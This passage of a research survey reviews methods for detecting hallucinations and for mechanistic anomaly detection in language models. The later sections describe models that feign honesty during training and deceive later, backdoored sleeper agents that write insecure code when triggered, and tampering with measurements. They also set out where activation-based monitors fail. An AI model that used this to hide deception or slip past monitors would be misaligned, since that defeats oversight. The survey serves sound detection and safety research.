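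Building the reference set requires questions with known correct answers. Li and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and counted the question as normal only if at least 18 resembled the correct one.

Sampling many answers takes far more computation than reading activations. In 2024 Kossen and colleagues proposed semantic entropy probes, which predict the entropy from the hidden states of a single pass. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes these probes as competitive with sampling but somewhat less accurate. The probes are trained to predict the computed entropy, so nobody has to label answers as true or false. This also means that even a perfectly trained probe would give a low score to a misconception that the model repeats every time.

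Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, measure disagreement in the activations themselves. Their EigenScore uses K = 10 sampled answers and takes the activation of each answer's last token at the middle layer. It subtracts from each of these vectors the average of the vector's own entries and places the results side by side as the columns of a matrix Z. The covariance matrix and the score are

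Σ = ZᵀZ, E = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) Σᵢ log λᵢ

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI, and the constant α = 0.001 keeps the logarithm finite. Each entry of Σ compares two answers and is large when their vectors point the same way.

If two answers have vectors of length 1 with inner product c, the eigenvalues of Σ are 1 + c and 1 − c. When the answers are identical, c is 1 and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so the score is about −3.1. When the vectors are at right angles, both eigenvalues are 1 and the score is about 0. More generally, answers with similar meanings have a low score because most of the eigenvalues are near zero. EigenScore compares an activation with those from the model's other answers to the same question, whereas the Mahalanobis distance compares it with those from thousands of other requests. EigenScore therefore needs neither labels nor a reference set.

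Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this score does not detect consistent errors. To address this, they clip the most extreme activations, the top and bottom 0.2% for each dimension, because they suspect that these make the model overconfident. Clipping is meant to make the sampled answers vary more when the model lacks the knowledge, but it cannot help if the model has firmly learned something false.

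On three open models, EigenScore beat word overlap between sampled answers by up to 5.6 AUROC points on one question set and 8.9 on another. On TriviaQA, the perplexity of the answer did best. Most answers there are one or two words long, so the averaging problem that affects perplexity in long texts hardly arises.

### Scores from a single answer

A detector can also compute the Mahalanobis distance for each token of an answer. Vazhentsev and colleagues proposed token-level density scores in 2025, and Belikova and Rykov list them among the methods based on the geometry of activations. Such a score could show which part of an answer looks unusual, whereas EigenScore gives one number for the whole question.

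Choosing the reference set is difficult. The model's ordinary answers include ordinary hallucinations, so using them as the reference makes any common type of mistake count as normal. Using only truthful answers requires someone to identify them first. Even then, an unusual surname can have an unusual activation whether or not it is correct. Learning which tokens and layers to weight most heavily also requires labelled answers.

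Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, look for evidence of conflict within a single answer. They suggest that when a text contradicts information the model represents internally, the activations may carry both the claim and signs of the contradiction, and so spread over more directions. To measure this, they form a matrix whose columns are the activations of successive tokens and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which show how strongly the activations extend in each direction. The D-Score is the number of singular values that satisfy

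σ₁ / σᵢ ≤ τ

With singular values of 10, 6, 3 and 0.5 and τ = 5, the cutoff is 2 and the score is 3.

The score needs no labelled training data, but it detected hallucinations poorly. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, its AUROC was 0.63 to 0.67 on a collection of factual errors and 0.57 to 0.62 on summaries of supplied documents. At a false positive rate of about 5%, it found only 12% to 18% of hallucinations. These figures are somewhat inflated because Raimondi and colleagues chose the best layer for each model from the results. They also warn that long or complex texts may raise the score even when they contain no errors.

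The researchers tested their explanation, that the D-Score responds to internal conflict, by keeping only the hallucinations that a model flagged when asked directly. If they are right, the D-Score should do better on these cases. The AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 on Llama 3 8B, but by less than 0.02 on Vicuna 7B and not at all on Llama 2 7B. These results give the explanation limited support, especially as the Llama 3 test had only 118 cases.

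### Probes for invented names and dates

Most of these methods give one score to a whole answer or question, but a long reply can contain dozens of correct facts and a few invented ones. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag individual invented names, dates, citations and similar details as the model writes them.

The training data came from prompts that ask for detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet marked the names and other details in each answer and searched the web for evidence to support them. Details counted as hallucinations if it found no support or not enough information. For the two main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, the training set had about 25,000 labelled answers from five models, including some short answers to trivia questions.

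The probe computes a probability pᵢ at each token from a layer near the end of the model. A plain token-by-token loss would treat every token in a wrong detail as wrong, even though the error in "born in 2002" may lie only in the last digits. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two kinds of cross-entropy loss:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ · CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ CE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

The first sum covers all tokens and gives those inside a marked detail ten times the weight. The second covers each marked detail s and counts only its highest-scoring token. ω rises gradually from 0 to 1 during training, so by the end the probe needs to give a high score to only one token of an invented detail.

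The table shows results on Llama 3.3 70B. The adapter probe also trains small additions to the model's weights. The last column gives the adapter probe's recall at a 10% false positive rate.

| Test material | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | Adapter probe, AUROC | Adapter probe, recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72 |
| Medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71 |
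| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65 |

The probes were not trained on the collections that supplied the medical and mathematical prompts. The probe did about as well on the medical prompts as on familiar material, so it was not simply recognising its training prompts. The mathematical result is more surprising, because the probe had to separate right solutions from wrong ones without any names or dates to check. Here the score for a solution was its highest token score, which tends to rise with length. If wrong solutions were also longer, that could explain part of the result. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe and semantic entropy both had an AUROC of about 0.85 on mathematics.

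Users would notice the false alarms. At the recall and false positive rate in the first row, in a reply with 40 correct details and 5 invented ones, the adapter probe would flag three or four of the invented details and about four of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried making the model stop and decline to answer whenever the score crossed a limit. They lost about half of the correct answers when they reduced hallucinations meaningfully this way, and they consider the method not yet reliable enough for production.

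Errors in the labels make the probes' true accuracy uncertain. A person who checked 50 details agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them. When Obeso and colleagues inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels. But the same process labelled the training and test answers, so probes could also have scored higher by reproducing the process's systematic errors.

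Obeso and colleagues also ran one model's answers through a second model and applied a probe trained on the second model. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of that for a model's own answers. These probes therefore seem to rely more on information available to any model that processes the text than on information specific to the model that wrote it.

### PARALLAX and its controls

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from badly constructed benchmarks. They tested 22 methods on six collections of labelled answers using Llama 3.3 70B, and ran a few of the methods on 11 other models. They say the prompts in four of the collections contain the correct answer, which a detector could exploit. They base their main conclusions on the other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth.

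Hussain and Kantarcioglu's supervised probe, DRIFT, uses differences between the activations of four upper layers. DRIFT and SAPLMA both had an AUROC of 0.91 on HaluBench. Both averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the methods that need no labels as near chance. They report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to supplied documents.

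These conclusions are less secure than they sound. The main evidence that answers leak into the prompt is a text-only control, which scored 0.98 on the HaluEval benchmark. This control measures the word overlap between an answer and the known correct answer. If the correct answer is "Paris", the control can separate "Paris" from "Lyon" even on a perfectly constructed benchmark. Its high score shows that right and wrong answers use different words, but not that a detector without access to the correct answer could tell them apart.

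A second test on HaluEval provides better evidence. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu replaced the supplied answers with freely generated ones, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The two sets of answers may contain different kinds of error, but a drop this large suggests that the original score was a poor measure of how well DRIFT detects a model's own mistakes. The text-only control also scored 0.77 on HaluBench, which is supposed to be free of the problem, so differences in wording may account for part of the 0.91 there.

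The paper describes HaluBench and RAGTruth as "live-generated", meaning that the model responds freely. But the labels come from the published datasets, and the method passes each prompt and its response through the model together. The 12 models therefore seem to have processed answers that other systems wrote. If so, the HaluBench result shows that a probe can help a model assess another system's answer, but not that the model's activations reveal an error while the model is making it.

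This matters even more for methods that compare sampled answers. EigenScore gives one score per question, based on the model's own answers. If a collection contains a right and a wrong answer to the same question, both get the same score, and the AUROC over such pairs is 0.5 however well the method measures uncertainty. According to the technical appendix, all text generation was also deterministic, in which case ten samples would be identical. EigenScore's AUROC was 0.50 on four of the six collections, as one would expect if there was no variation between samples to measure.

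But another method that trains a probe on how much activations vary across ten samples scored 0.78 on RAGTruth. That would be impossible if all the samples were identical, so the description of the experiment must be wrong or incomplete. This score and the 0.39 from PRISM, another method, also contradict the claim that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. On HaluBench, two of the label-free methods scored 0.67, which is weak but better than chance.

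The variance method scored only 0.27 on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu take this as a sign that models state popular myths with unusually little internal variation. If they are right, this is direct evidence that some hallucinations look more normal than true statements. But a probe trained on labelled examples should have learned that low variation indicates a myth and scored well above 0.5.

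Another possible explanation is the split between training and test data. TruthfulQA has a right and a wrong answer to each question, and the split seems not to have kept these pairs together. If the ten samples depended only on the question, both answers would have the same features but opposite labels, so a probe that learned the label of one answer in training would tend to mislabel the other in testing.

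### Shortcuts in the data

Dubanowska and colleagues, at the Samsung AI Research Center in Warsaw, found a different problem with RAGTruth. The collection mixes the tasks of answering questions, summarising articles and writing text from structured data. Human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama 2 7B's answers on the structured-data task, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. A detector can therefore do well by recognising which task an answer comes from.

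With 100 answers per task, these rates would give 184 hallucinated answers and 116 sound ones. A rule that flags every answer written from structured data would catch 86 of the 184 hallucinated answers (47%) and wrongly flag 14 of the 116 sound ones (12%). Its AUROC would be (1 + 0.47 − 0.12)/2, or about 0.67, although it doesn't use the content of the answers. On the real test set, which has a different mix of tasks, the same rule had an AUROC of 0.71. SAPLMA had 0.70, semantic entropy probes 0.71, and ReDeEP, a more elaborate method based on the model's attention to the source, 0.73 to 0.75.

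ReDeEP did much worse within each task, with AUROCs of 0.40 on structured data, 0.64 on questions and 0.58 on summaries. The structured data has a distinctive format, and a linear probe on Llama 2's activations could recognise the task perfectly. A detector trained on the whole collection could easily have learned to recognise the task too.

Dubanowska and colleagues still found some signal after separating the tasks. Their linear probes, trained on labelled answers, had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.69 within each task. Picking the best layer from the results may have raised these figures, but they are still higher than the near-chance figures Hussain and Kantarcioglu report for most methods on the same collection. One possible reason is that Dubanowska and colleagues' probes examined a model's own answers.

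The signal did not carry over to a different collection. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and applied them to SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages, the AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. *PARALLAX* reports a similar result for DRIFT, which had an AUROC of only 0.52 when trained on HaluBench and tested on RAGTruth, and 0.31 when the two collections were swapped.

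Another problem arises when the model itself relies on a shortcut. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied this with invented biographies of 20,000 people. They linked each surname to particular facts, such as a birthplace. The surname determined the fact with probability ρ, which they varied, and otherwise they picked the fact at random. They then trained small language models on some of the biographies and tested several detectors, including perplexity, entropy and linear probes.

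When surnames don't predict birthplaces (ρ = 0), a model has no basis for guessing where an unfamiliar person was born, and some of the detectors worked well. Detection performance fell sharply as ρ rose. At ρ = 0.9, the surname gives the right answer for at least nine people in ten, so it makes sense for the model to guess confidently from the surname every time. Its internal state is then similar whether the guess is right or wrong.

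Real training data contains similar associations, although nobody controls their strength. Wang and colleagues estimated it from how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. On two open models with 20 and 30 billion parameters, every detector did worse as this overlap increased. In the group with the most overlap, most detectors were barely better than chance. For GPT-5, Wang and colleagues could measure only the model's stated confidence and the agreement between its answers, because they had no access to its activations. Both measures rose with the overlap, which supports their account of confident errors. These results do not test probes, although they present GPT-5 as evidence that inner-state probing fails.

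### Scores that depend on the benchmark

These disputes are hard to settle by comparing published figures, because each benchmark measures something different. Belikova and Rykov describe a detector's score as depending on both the detector and the benchmark. They compare benchmarks by where the errors came from, which types of error the labels distinguish, and whether they apply to whole answers, claims or shorter passages. The errors in SAPLMA's data were created by swapping entries in a table, while Obeso and colleagues used errors that models made while writing long answers. An AUROC of 0.87 for individual details is not directly comparable with one of 0.91 for whole answers.

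One test showed how much the choice of measure matters, using 154 answers in which several people had marked the hallucinated passages. It treated one person's marks as a detector's output and the other people's marks as correct. For the same detector output, the F1 score for exact matches was 0.29 when the correct marks included only what most of the others had marked, and 0.07 when they included everything that any of them had marked. A measure that accepts any mark lying inside the correct ones rose from 0.41 to 0.75.

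Belikova and Rykov, who proposed that more lenient measure, show that a detector would get a perfect score by marking a single character in each hallucinated passage. They therefore recommend also reporting how much of each passage the detector found.

### Evidence that probes detect more than shortcuts

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, provide some of the best evidence for supervised detectors. They had Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B write ten answers to each question in four collections, so each model's activations came from its own answers. They also put all answers to a question in either the training data or the test data, since a detector can otherwise memorise which questions are difficult.

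The LOTUS detector summarises the activations of nine middle layers by their highest values, their 5th and 95th percentiles, and the changes from layer to layer. It compresses these summaries to 896 numbers without using labels, then trains a classifier on them using labelled answers. Its AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.92, compared with 0.52 to 0.63 for semantic entropy and 0.48 to 0.71 for EigenScore on the same answers.

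The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the sampling methods. Sharma and colleagues took the ten answers from a single beam search, which keeps the ten most promising candidates as the model generates text. These answers are not independent random samples, so the differences between them may be a weaker measure of the model's uncertainty.

A detector can also raise its ordinary AUROC by recognising difficult questions. One that gave 0.9 to every answer to a hard question and 0.1 to every answer to an easy one could score well without distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. Sharma and colleagues therefore also calculated the AUROC within each question, where this detector would score exactly 0.5. LOTUS scored between 0.81 and 0.88 on the two collections they tested this way, close to its ordinary scores. The score of HARP, another supervised detector, fell from about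 0.78 to 0.68 on TruthfulQA with Qwen, so part of its apparent success came from recognising hard questions.

This rules out question difficulty and task recognition as the main explanations for LOTUS's results, since the compared answers respond to the same prompt. Other shortcuts remain possible. Sharma and colleagues labelled answers automatically by their similarity to a reference answer, so a correct answer with unusual phrasing could be labelled wrong. They also trained and tested LOTUS on the same collection each time, so it is unclear whether it would work on another.

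The results from medicine and mathematics are the strongest evidence against Dubanowska and colleagues' position on that question. Obeso and colleagues trained on long answers about many subjects, while the detectors that failed on SQuAD were trained on RAGTruth's three tasks. The range of training data seems to matter, as it did for jailbreak probes. When Obeso and colleagues trained probes only on short trivia answers, AUROC on long answers was about 0.10 lower than for probes trained on long answers, and adding more trivia did not close the gap. Probes trained only on long answers lost less than 0.05 AUROC on trivia. Long answers also take much more work to label, because labeling them means checking every detail.

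## Mechanistic anomaly detection: answers produced for unusual reasons

Unlike hallucination detection, mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work even when an output looks right. It matters most when nobody can check the output directly, because a change in how the model produced it may be the only warning.

### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed the method in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces it with a thought experiment. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model has but may not output.) A model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour, but the owner wants to know whether the diamond in the vault will stay there. If a robber swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or tampers with the cameras, the model predicts the same pictures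 as it would if nobody had touched the diamond.

Making the model more accurate doesn't help, because its prediction is correct in both cases. Labelled examples of theft might help, but the owner may not recognise the best fakes. Christiano therefore starts with situations in which the diamond appears to stay because it really does. The predictions in these cases follow a very specific pattern, in which several cameras show the same object from different angles and the object hardly changes from frame to frame. An explanation of how the model's weights produce this pattern is the "normal reason" for the prediction. The test for a new input is whether the same explanation applies.

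Suppose the usual explanation for the camera images is that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the arrangement of atoms changes without changing the picture. The usual explanation no longer holds, so the case counts as an anomaly even though every pixel is ordinary.

In more general terms, let f(x) be some property of the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts a picture of a safe diamond, and let E[f] be the average of f on the reference set. For a new input x*, the task is to work out how much of the difference

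f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the causes that make f vary on the reference set, and how much comes from new ones. This is not the same as asking whether x* is unusual. A model may process a strange input in its normal way, or an ordinary input in an abnormal way.

Christiano hoped that the method would also catch deception. A model might answer honestly during training only because honesty keeps it in use, then start giving false answers once they serve its goals better. It would then be answering for a new reason, and a detector might flag the first false answer. But it is not obvious that the reason is new, since the model could be described as doing whatever served its goals both before and after the change. The normal reason has to be defined narrowly enough to exclude the false answer but broadly enough to include harmless changes, such as a new kind of lock that keeps the diamond safe for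 a slightly different reason.

### Explanations for large models

An explanation in this sense must show why the pattern in the model's outputs follows from its weights and the kind of inputs it receives. Pointing out that training rewarded accurate predictions isn't enough, because that explains where the weights came from, not how they work. Christiano is looking for a weaker kind of argument than a proof, which would be out of reach for a complex model. The argument would give a best estimate, and new information could overturn it. The explanation must also be precise enough to test on a single input. In 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of such an explanation, and Christiano saw a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible even with one.

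ARC has since concentrated on a narrower problem. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the goal as understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success for simple networks with random weights and no attention. Its method estimates the average output of such a network without running it, and is more accurate than sampling when the network is wide. These networks are untrained, however, and the trained networks on which ARC reported progress in 2025 had only two layers.

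No such explanation exists for a large language model. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives the example that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple mathematics problems, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. ARC's plan requires that finding an explanation for a behaviour is not much harder than training a model to behave that way, and Christiano puts the chance of that below 50%.

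Anomaly detection now has a minor place in that plan. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC, who does not speak for the whole organisation, lists five ingredients and marks only anomaly detection as optional. The researcher describes it as "mostly on the back burner" and says nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, though some colleagues remain optimistic. Christiano still expects explanations to help in judging outputs by their causes, but has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations in the first place is probably harder.

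Experimenters therefore use activation statistics instead of an explanation, comparing each answer's activations with those from normally produced answers. This assumes that a new reason for an answer changes the activations noticeably and that harmless novelty changes them less.

### Measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the thought experiment into four datasets. Each case has a true outcome and several yes-or-no measurements of it. In the trusted set, the measurements always match the outcome. The untrusted set includes fake positives, where all the measurements are good but the outcome is bad. The detector has to tell these from real positives, where the outcome is good too, without outcome labels for the untrusted set.

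One dataset consists of short Python programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" alter a list that initially contains a diamond object. Three measurements check the shine, hardness and printed description of the list's contents. In one fake positive, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. The protector has already rewritten the functions that report shine and description, so all three checks pass.

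Another dataset uses programming exercises, with test results as the measurements. A function that should add two numbers but doubles the first instead still passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. Of the other two datasets, one contains stories about an AI system that may deceive an auditor about its profits, and the other contains texts that a language model has edited according to a list of conditions.

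Roger and colleagues trained a model to predict the measurements and then trained probes on its activations. They trained one probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, hoping that fake positives would look stranger than real ones. They trained another to recognize failed tampering, using inconsistent measurements as examples. If one camera shows the diamond and another shows an empty vault, somebody has probably interfered, so nobody has to label the example. They could then use this probe to look for similar activations when all the measurements agree.

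The probe trained on inconsistent measurements did best on the stories and clearly beat simple baselines on the edited texts, but on both it fell well short of a probe trained on the true outcomes. None of the special methods helped much on the programming exercises. Four methods beat the baselines on the diamond programs, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the probe trained on true outcomes. On the stories, some detectors trained only on trusted cases had AUROCs well below 0.5, which means they tended to rank the untrusted cases in the wrong order.

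### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created a benchmark in which they knew the reason for each answer because they had trained it into the model. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and follows a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. In addition problems with Bob's name, the model accepts a result if its first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78. In geography questions with his name, it says a city is the capital of its region if it is the largest city there. The largest city often is the capital, so the faulty rule can still produce a correct answer.

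Mallen and colleagues fit the detector only to the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name in the prompt. They train a probe at each layer to predict the correct answer, and combine the probes' outputs into a vector with one number per layer. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance of this vector. Because the vector has only a few dozen entries, its covariance is much easier to estimate than that of raw activations.

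The test used the hardest quarter of the questions, with Bob's cases as the anomalies. The best types of probe averaged an AUROC of 0.95. EleutherAI, the research group where the benchmark originated, reported an AUROC close to 0.99 on tasks where the models had learned strongly different behaviour for the two names. Detection may have succeeded because the activations held the correct answer even when the model gave Bob's answer. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's hard questions had an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's.

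Mallen and colleagues warn that setting a threshold may be difficult, because a detector fitted to easy questions must also accept honest answers to hard ones. Their AUROC doesn't measure this difficulty because it compares Bob's hard questions only with Alice's hard questions.

### Many names instead of two

A detector could score perfectly on this benchmark just by detecting the name "Bob", because it never appears in the reference set and any trace of it in the activations is unfamiliar. EleutherAI therefore used 16 names that call for correct answers and 16 that call for the faulty rule. The reference set contains four names from the first group, and the test uses 12 other names from each group. Every test name is therefore new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicates the faulty rule. With this change, detection got worse or failed to improve on every task except modular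 addition.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on the harder version. Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the detectors' mean and best AUROC for each task.

| Task | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
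|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Language inference | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
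| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but on Llama the average detector was close to chance or below it on every other task. On three of those other tasks (hemispheres, language inference and science questions), Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was nothing to detect. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded cases without anomalous behaviour, but the Llama average of 0.74 appears to include these three tasks. Without them it would be about 0.83 or a little higher.

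The clearest failure is on the city populations task, which asks whether a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. Bob says yes if the city is in one of the ten most populous countries. Llama learned this rule, but the best detector had an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.99 on Mistral. The task is also flawed, because the correct answer was yes for all of Alice's easy questions and no for all of the hard ones. The detectors may have responded to this difference in answers, but it was also present in the Mistral tests.

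In its update on Llama, EleutherAI called the results discouraging. It concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect, and it gave the work lower priority. Llama is the more capable of the two models, but two models are too few to show whether more capable models are harder to monitor. Johnston and colleagues note that earlier work found anomaly detection easier on larger models.

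These tests measure how well a detector ranks anomalous inputs above normal ones, not how many anomalies it catches at a low false positive rate. As a rough guide, if normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a recall of 50% at a 1% false positive rate, 0.82 to 15%, and 0.74 to 8%.

The detectors also worked when the answer was correct. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where Bob's rule gives the correct answer and 0.79 on questions where it doesn't. This is encouraging because mechanistic anomaly detection should work even when the answer looks fine. But the model has to represent which group a name belongs to in order to choose an answer, and a detector could be responding to that. In a real failure, the prompt may not contain a cue like the name.

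### How far apart the activations lie

Detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers. Across them, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.99 between the Mahalanobis distance and a count of sparse autoencoder features that had never been active on the reference set. AUROC measures overall performance, so the detectors may still have flagged different individual cases. But the high correlations suggest that new ways of scoring the same activations will add little.

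Performance depended mainly on how far apart the two groups lay, which Johnston and colleagues measured at each layer as

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / tr(Σ)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the mean activations for Alice-like and Bob-like names, Σ is the covariance of all test cases together, and tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances across all dimensions. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were an exception, perhaps because nearly all easy questions had the answer "true" and nearly all hard ones "false".

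A simplified calculation gives similar limits. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, each with a variance of 1. If S is 0.01, the squared distance between the group means is about 41, so the means are about 6.4 standard deviations apart. A probe trained on labelled examples of both groups could separate them almost perfectly.

The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in all 4,096 directions, most of which are noise here. The squared distance averages 4,096 for Alice's cases, with a standard deviation of about 90. The average for Bob's cases is only 41 higher, which gives an AUROC of about 0.63. If S is 0.1, Bob's average is about 410 higher and the AUROC is above 0.99. A detector fitted only to normal data can therefore miss a clear signal, because that data doesn't show which direction matters.

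An operator can't calculate S in advance, because that requires examples of the anomaly. EleutherAI tried the variance of the model's output scores as a substitute that doesn't need such examples, but it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in S.

### Attribution patching

One way to reduce the noise is to keep only the differences that affect the answer. Attribution patching estimates how much the answer would change if one part of the model had produced a different activation. Let G be the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", and let a be the activation of one attention head, a unit within a layer's attention part. Replacing a with the head's average activation ā changes G by approximately

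ΔG ≈ (ā − a)ᵀ ∂G/∂a

The gradient ∂G/∂a gives the change in G for a small change in each entry of a. If the replacement changes a single entry by 2, and G rises by 0.5 per unit of that entry, the estimated effect is 1. Measuring the effects exactly would require running the model again for every head, whereas one backward pass provides all the gradients. The estimated effects for the heads in a layer form a new vector, which is scored with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor. A change of topic might shift the activations a lot but barely affect these estimates.

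The new attribution features did not reliably outperform plain activations. With the local outlier factor, both had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral, while on Llama attribution had 0.73 and activations 0.76. With the Mahalanobis distance on Llama, attribution had 0.64 and activations 0.74.

Attribution did carry different information from activations. The two kinds of detector had a correlation of only 0.60 in their results, and attribution sometimes worked where activations failed. On language inference with Mistral, for example, EleutherAI measured an AUROC of 0.91 for attribution and 0.57 for activations, both with the Mahalanobis distance. But simple combinations of the two did no better overall than activations alone.

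EleutherAI's other experiments suggest some reasons. When the researchers swapped in activations from matching Bob prompts, a connection between the MLPs of layers 30 and 31 played a large part in switching behaviour on several tasks. The detection features measured only attention heads, so they could not capture this connection directly. The scoring rules may also have missed useful patterns. For city populations, a two-dimensional map of the effects at the first layer clearly separated the two groups, yet the local outlier factor did not do especially well there. The formula also treats the model as linear, which may be inaccurate when the average activation is far from the actual one.

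### Single cases and batches

All the scores so far are computed for each case separately, which is necessary to stop a failure the first time it occurs. If detection can wait, the detector can also use a batch of unlabelled new cases. EleutherAI's best batch method rescales the activations so that the reference set has a variance of 1 in every direction, then gives extra weight to directions in which the new batch has a variance above 1.

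If a share p of the batch is anomalous and lies δ units from the normal cases along some direction, the variance in that direction is

1 + p(1 − p)δ²

With δ = 3 and half the batch anomalous, the variance is 3.25, which stands out. If only 1% of the batch is anomalous, the variance is about 1.09, which would be easy to miss among thousands of directions.

In EleutherAI's first tests on Mistral, the best batch method had an average AUROC of 0.94. The best single-case method, the Mahalanobis distance, had 0.87, though Johnston and colleagues later reported 0.82 for it. On Llama, the batch method had 0.79 and the best single-case method 0.76. The benchmark suits batch scoring because Bob always uses the same faulty rule for a given task. EleutherAI notes that the advantage might disappear if there were more kinds of anomaly than examples of them.

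### Probes for sleeper agents

Anthropic reported much better results in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). Sleeper agents are models that researchers have given a backdoor, so that a trigger makes them write insecure code or insult the user. Anthropic built linear detectors from generic pairs of text, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet the detectors had AUROCs above 0.99. They also worked well across several base models, triggers and training methods.

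Johnston and colleagues adapted the idea to quirky models. They trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements and used its output to look for Bob's answers. Its average AUROC on Mistral was only 0.64. In EleutherAI's results by task, the probe did well on city populations (0.91) and hemispheres (0.84) but scored 0.41 on addition.

The comparison is not a direct replication, since the probe was trained on misconceptions instead of danger and Bob's mistakes are not deliberate. A false belief about geography may resemble a common misconception more than an arithmetic rule does. Builders of these probes don't need examples of the actual failure, but they have to guess what kind of failure it will be.

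The sleeper agents may also have been unusually easy to monitor. Anthropic found that the models' activations linearly and very prominently represented whether a prompt would set off the harmful behaviour. Nobody knows whether the same would be true of a model that became deceptive without researchers training it to.

### Influence functions

The main follow-up in 2026 does not use activations at all. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether trusted examples can account for a model's answer. They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and record how the loss on each input changes from copy to copy. If two answers depend on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together. The score for an input x with answer ŷ is the average correlation with n trusted examples zᵢ:

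r(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr( ℓ(zᵢ), ℓ(x, ŷ) )

where ℓ is the loss, and each correlation runs over the altered copies. A low score suggests that the model produced the answer in an unusual way. The method builds on influence functions, which statisticians developed to measure how much individual data points affect a fitted model. ŷ is the model's own answer, so the detector doesn't need to know the correct one.

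Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must leave ordinary performance intact, or developers would notice it in testing. It should therefore depend mostly on weight changes that have little effect on performance on ordinary inputs, and the losses on inputs that trigger it should correlate only weakly with the losses on ordinary inputs. In practice, the separation is incomplete because some weight changes affect both.

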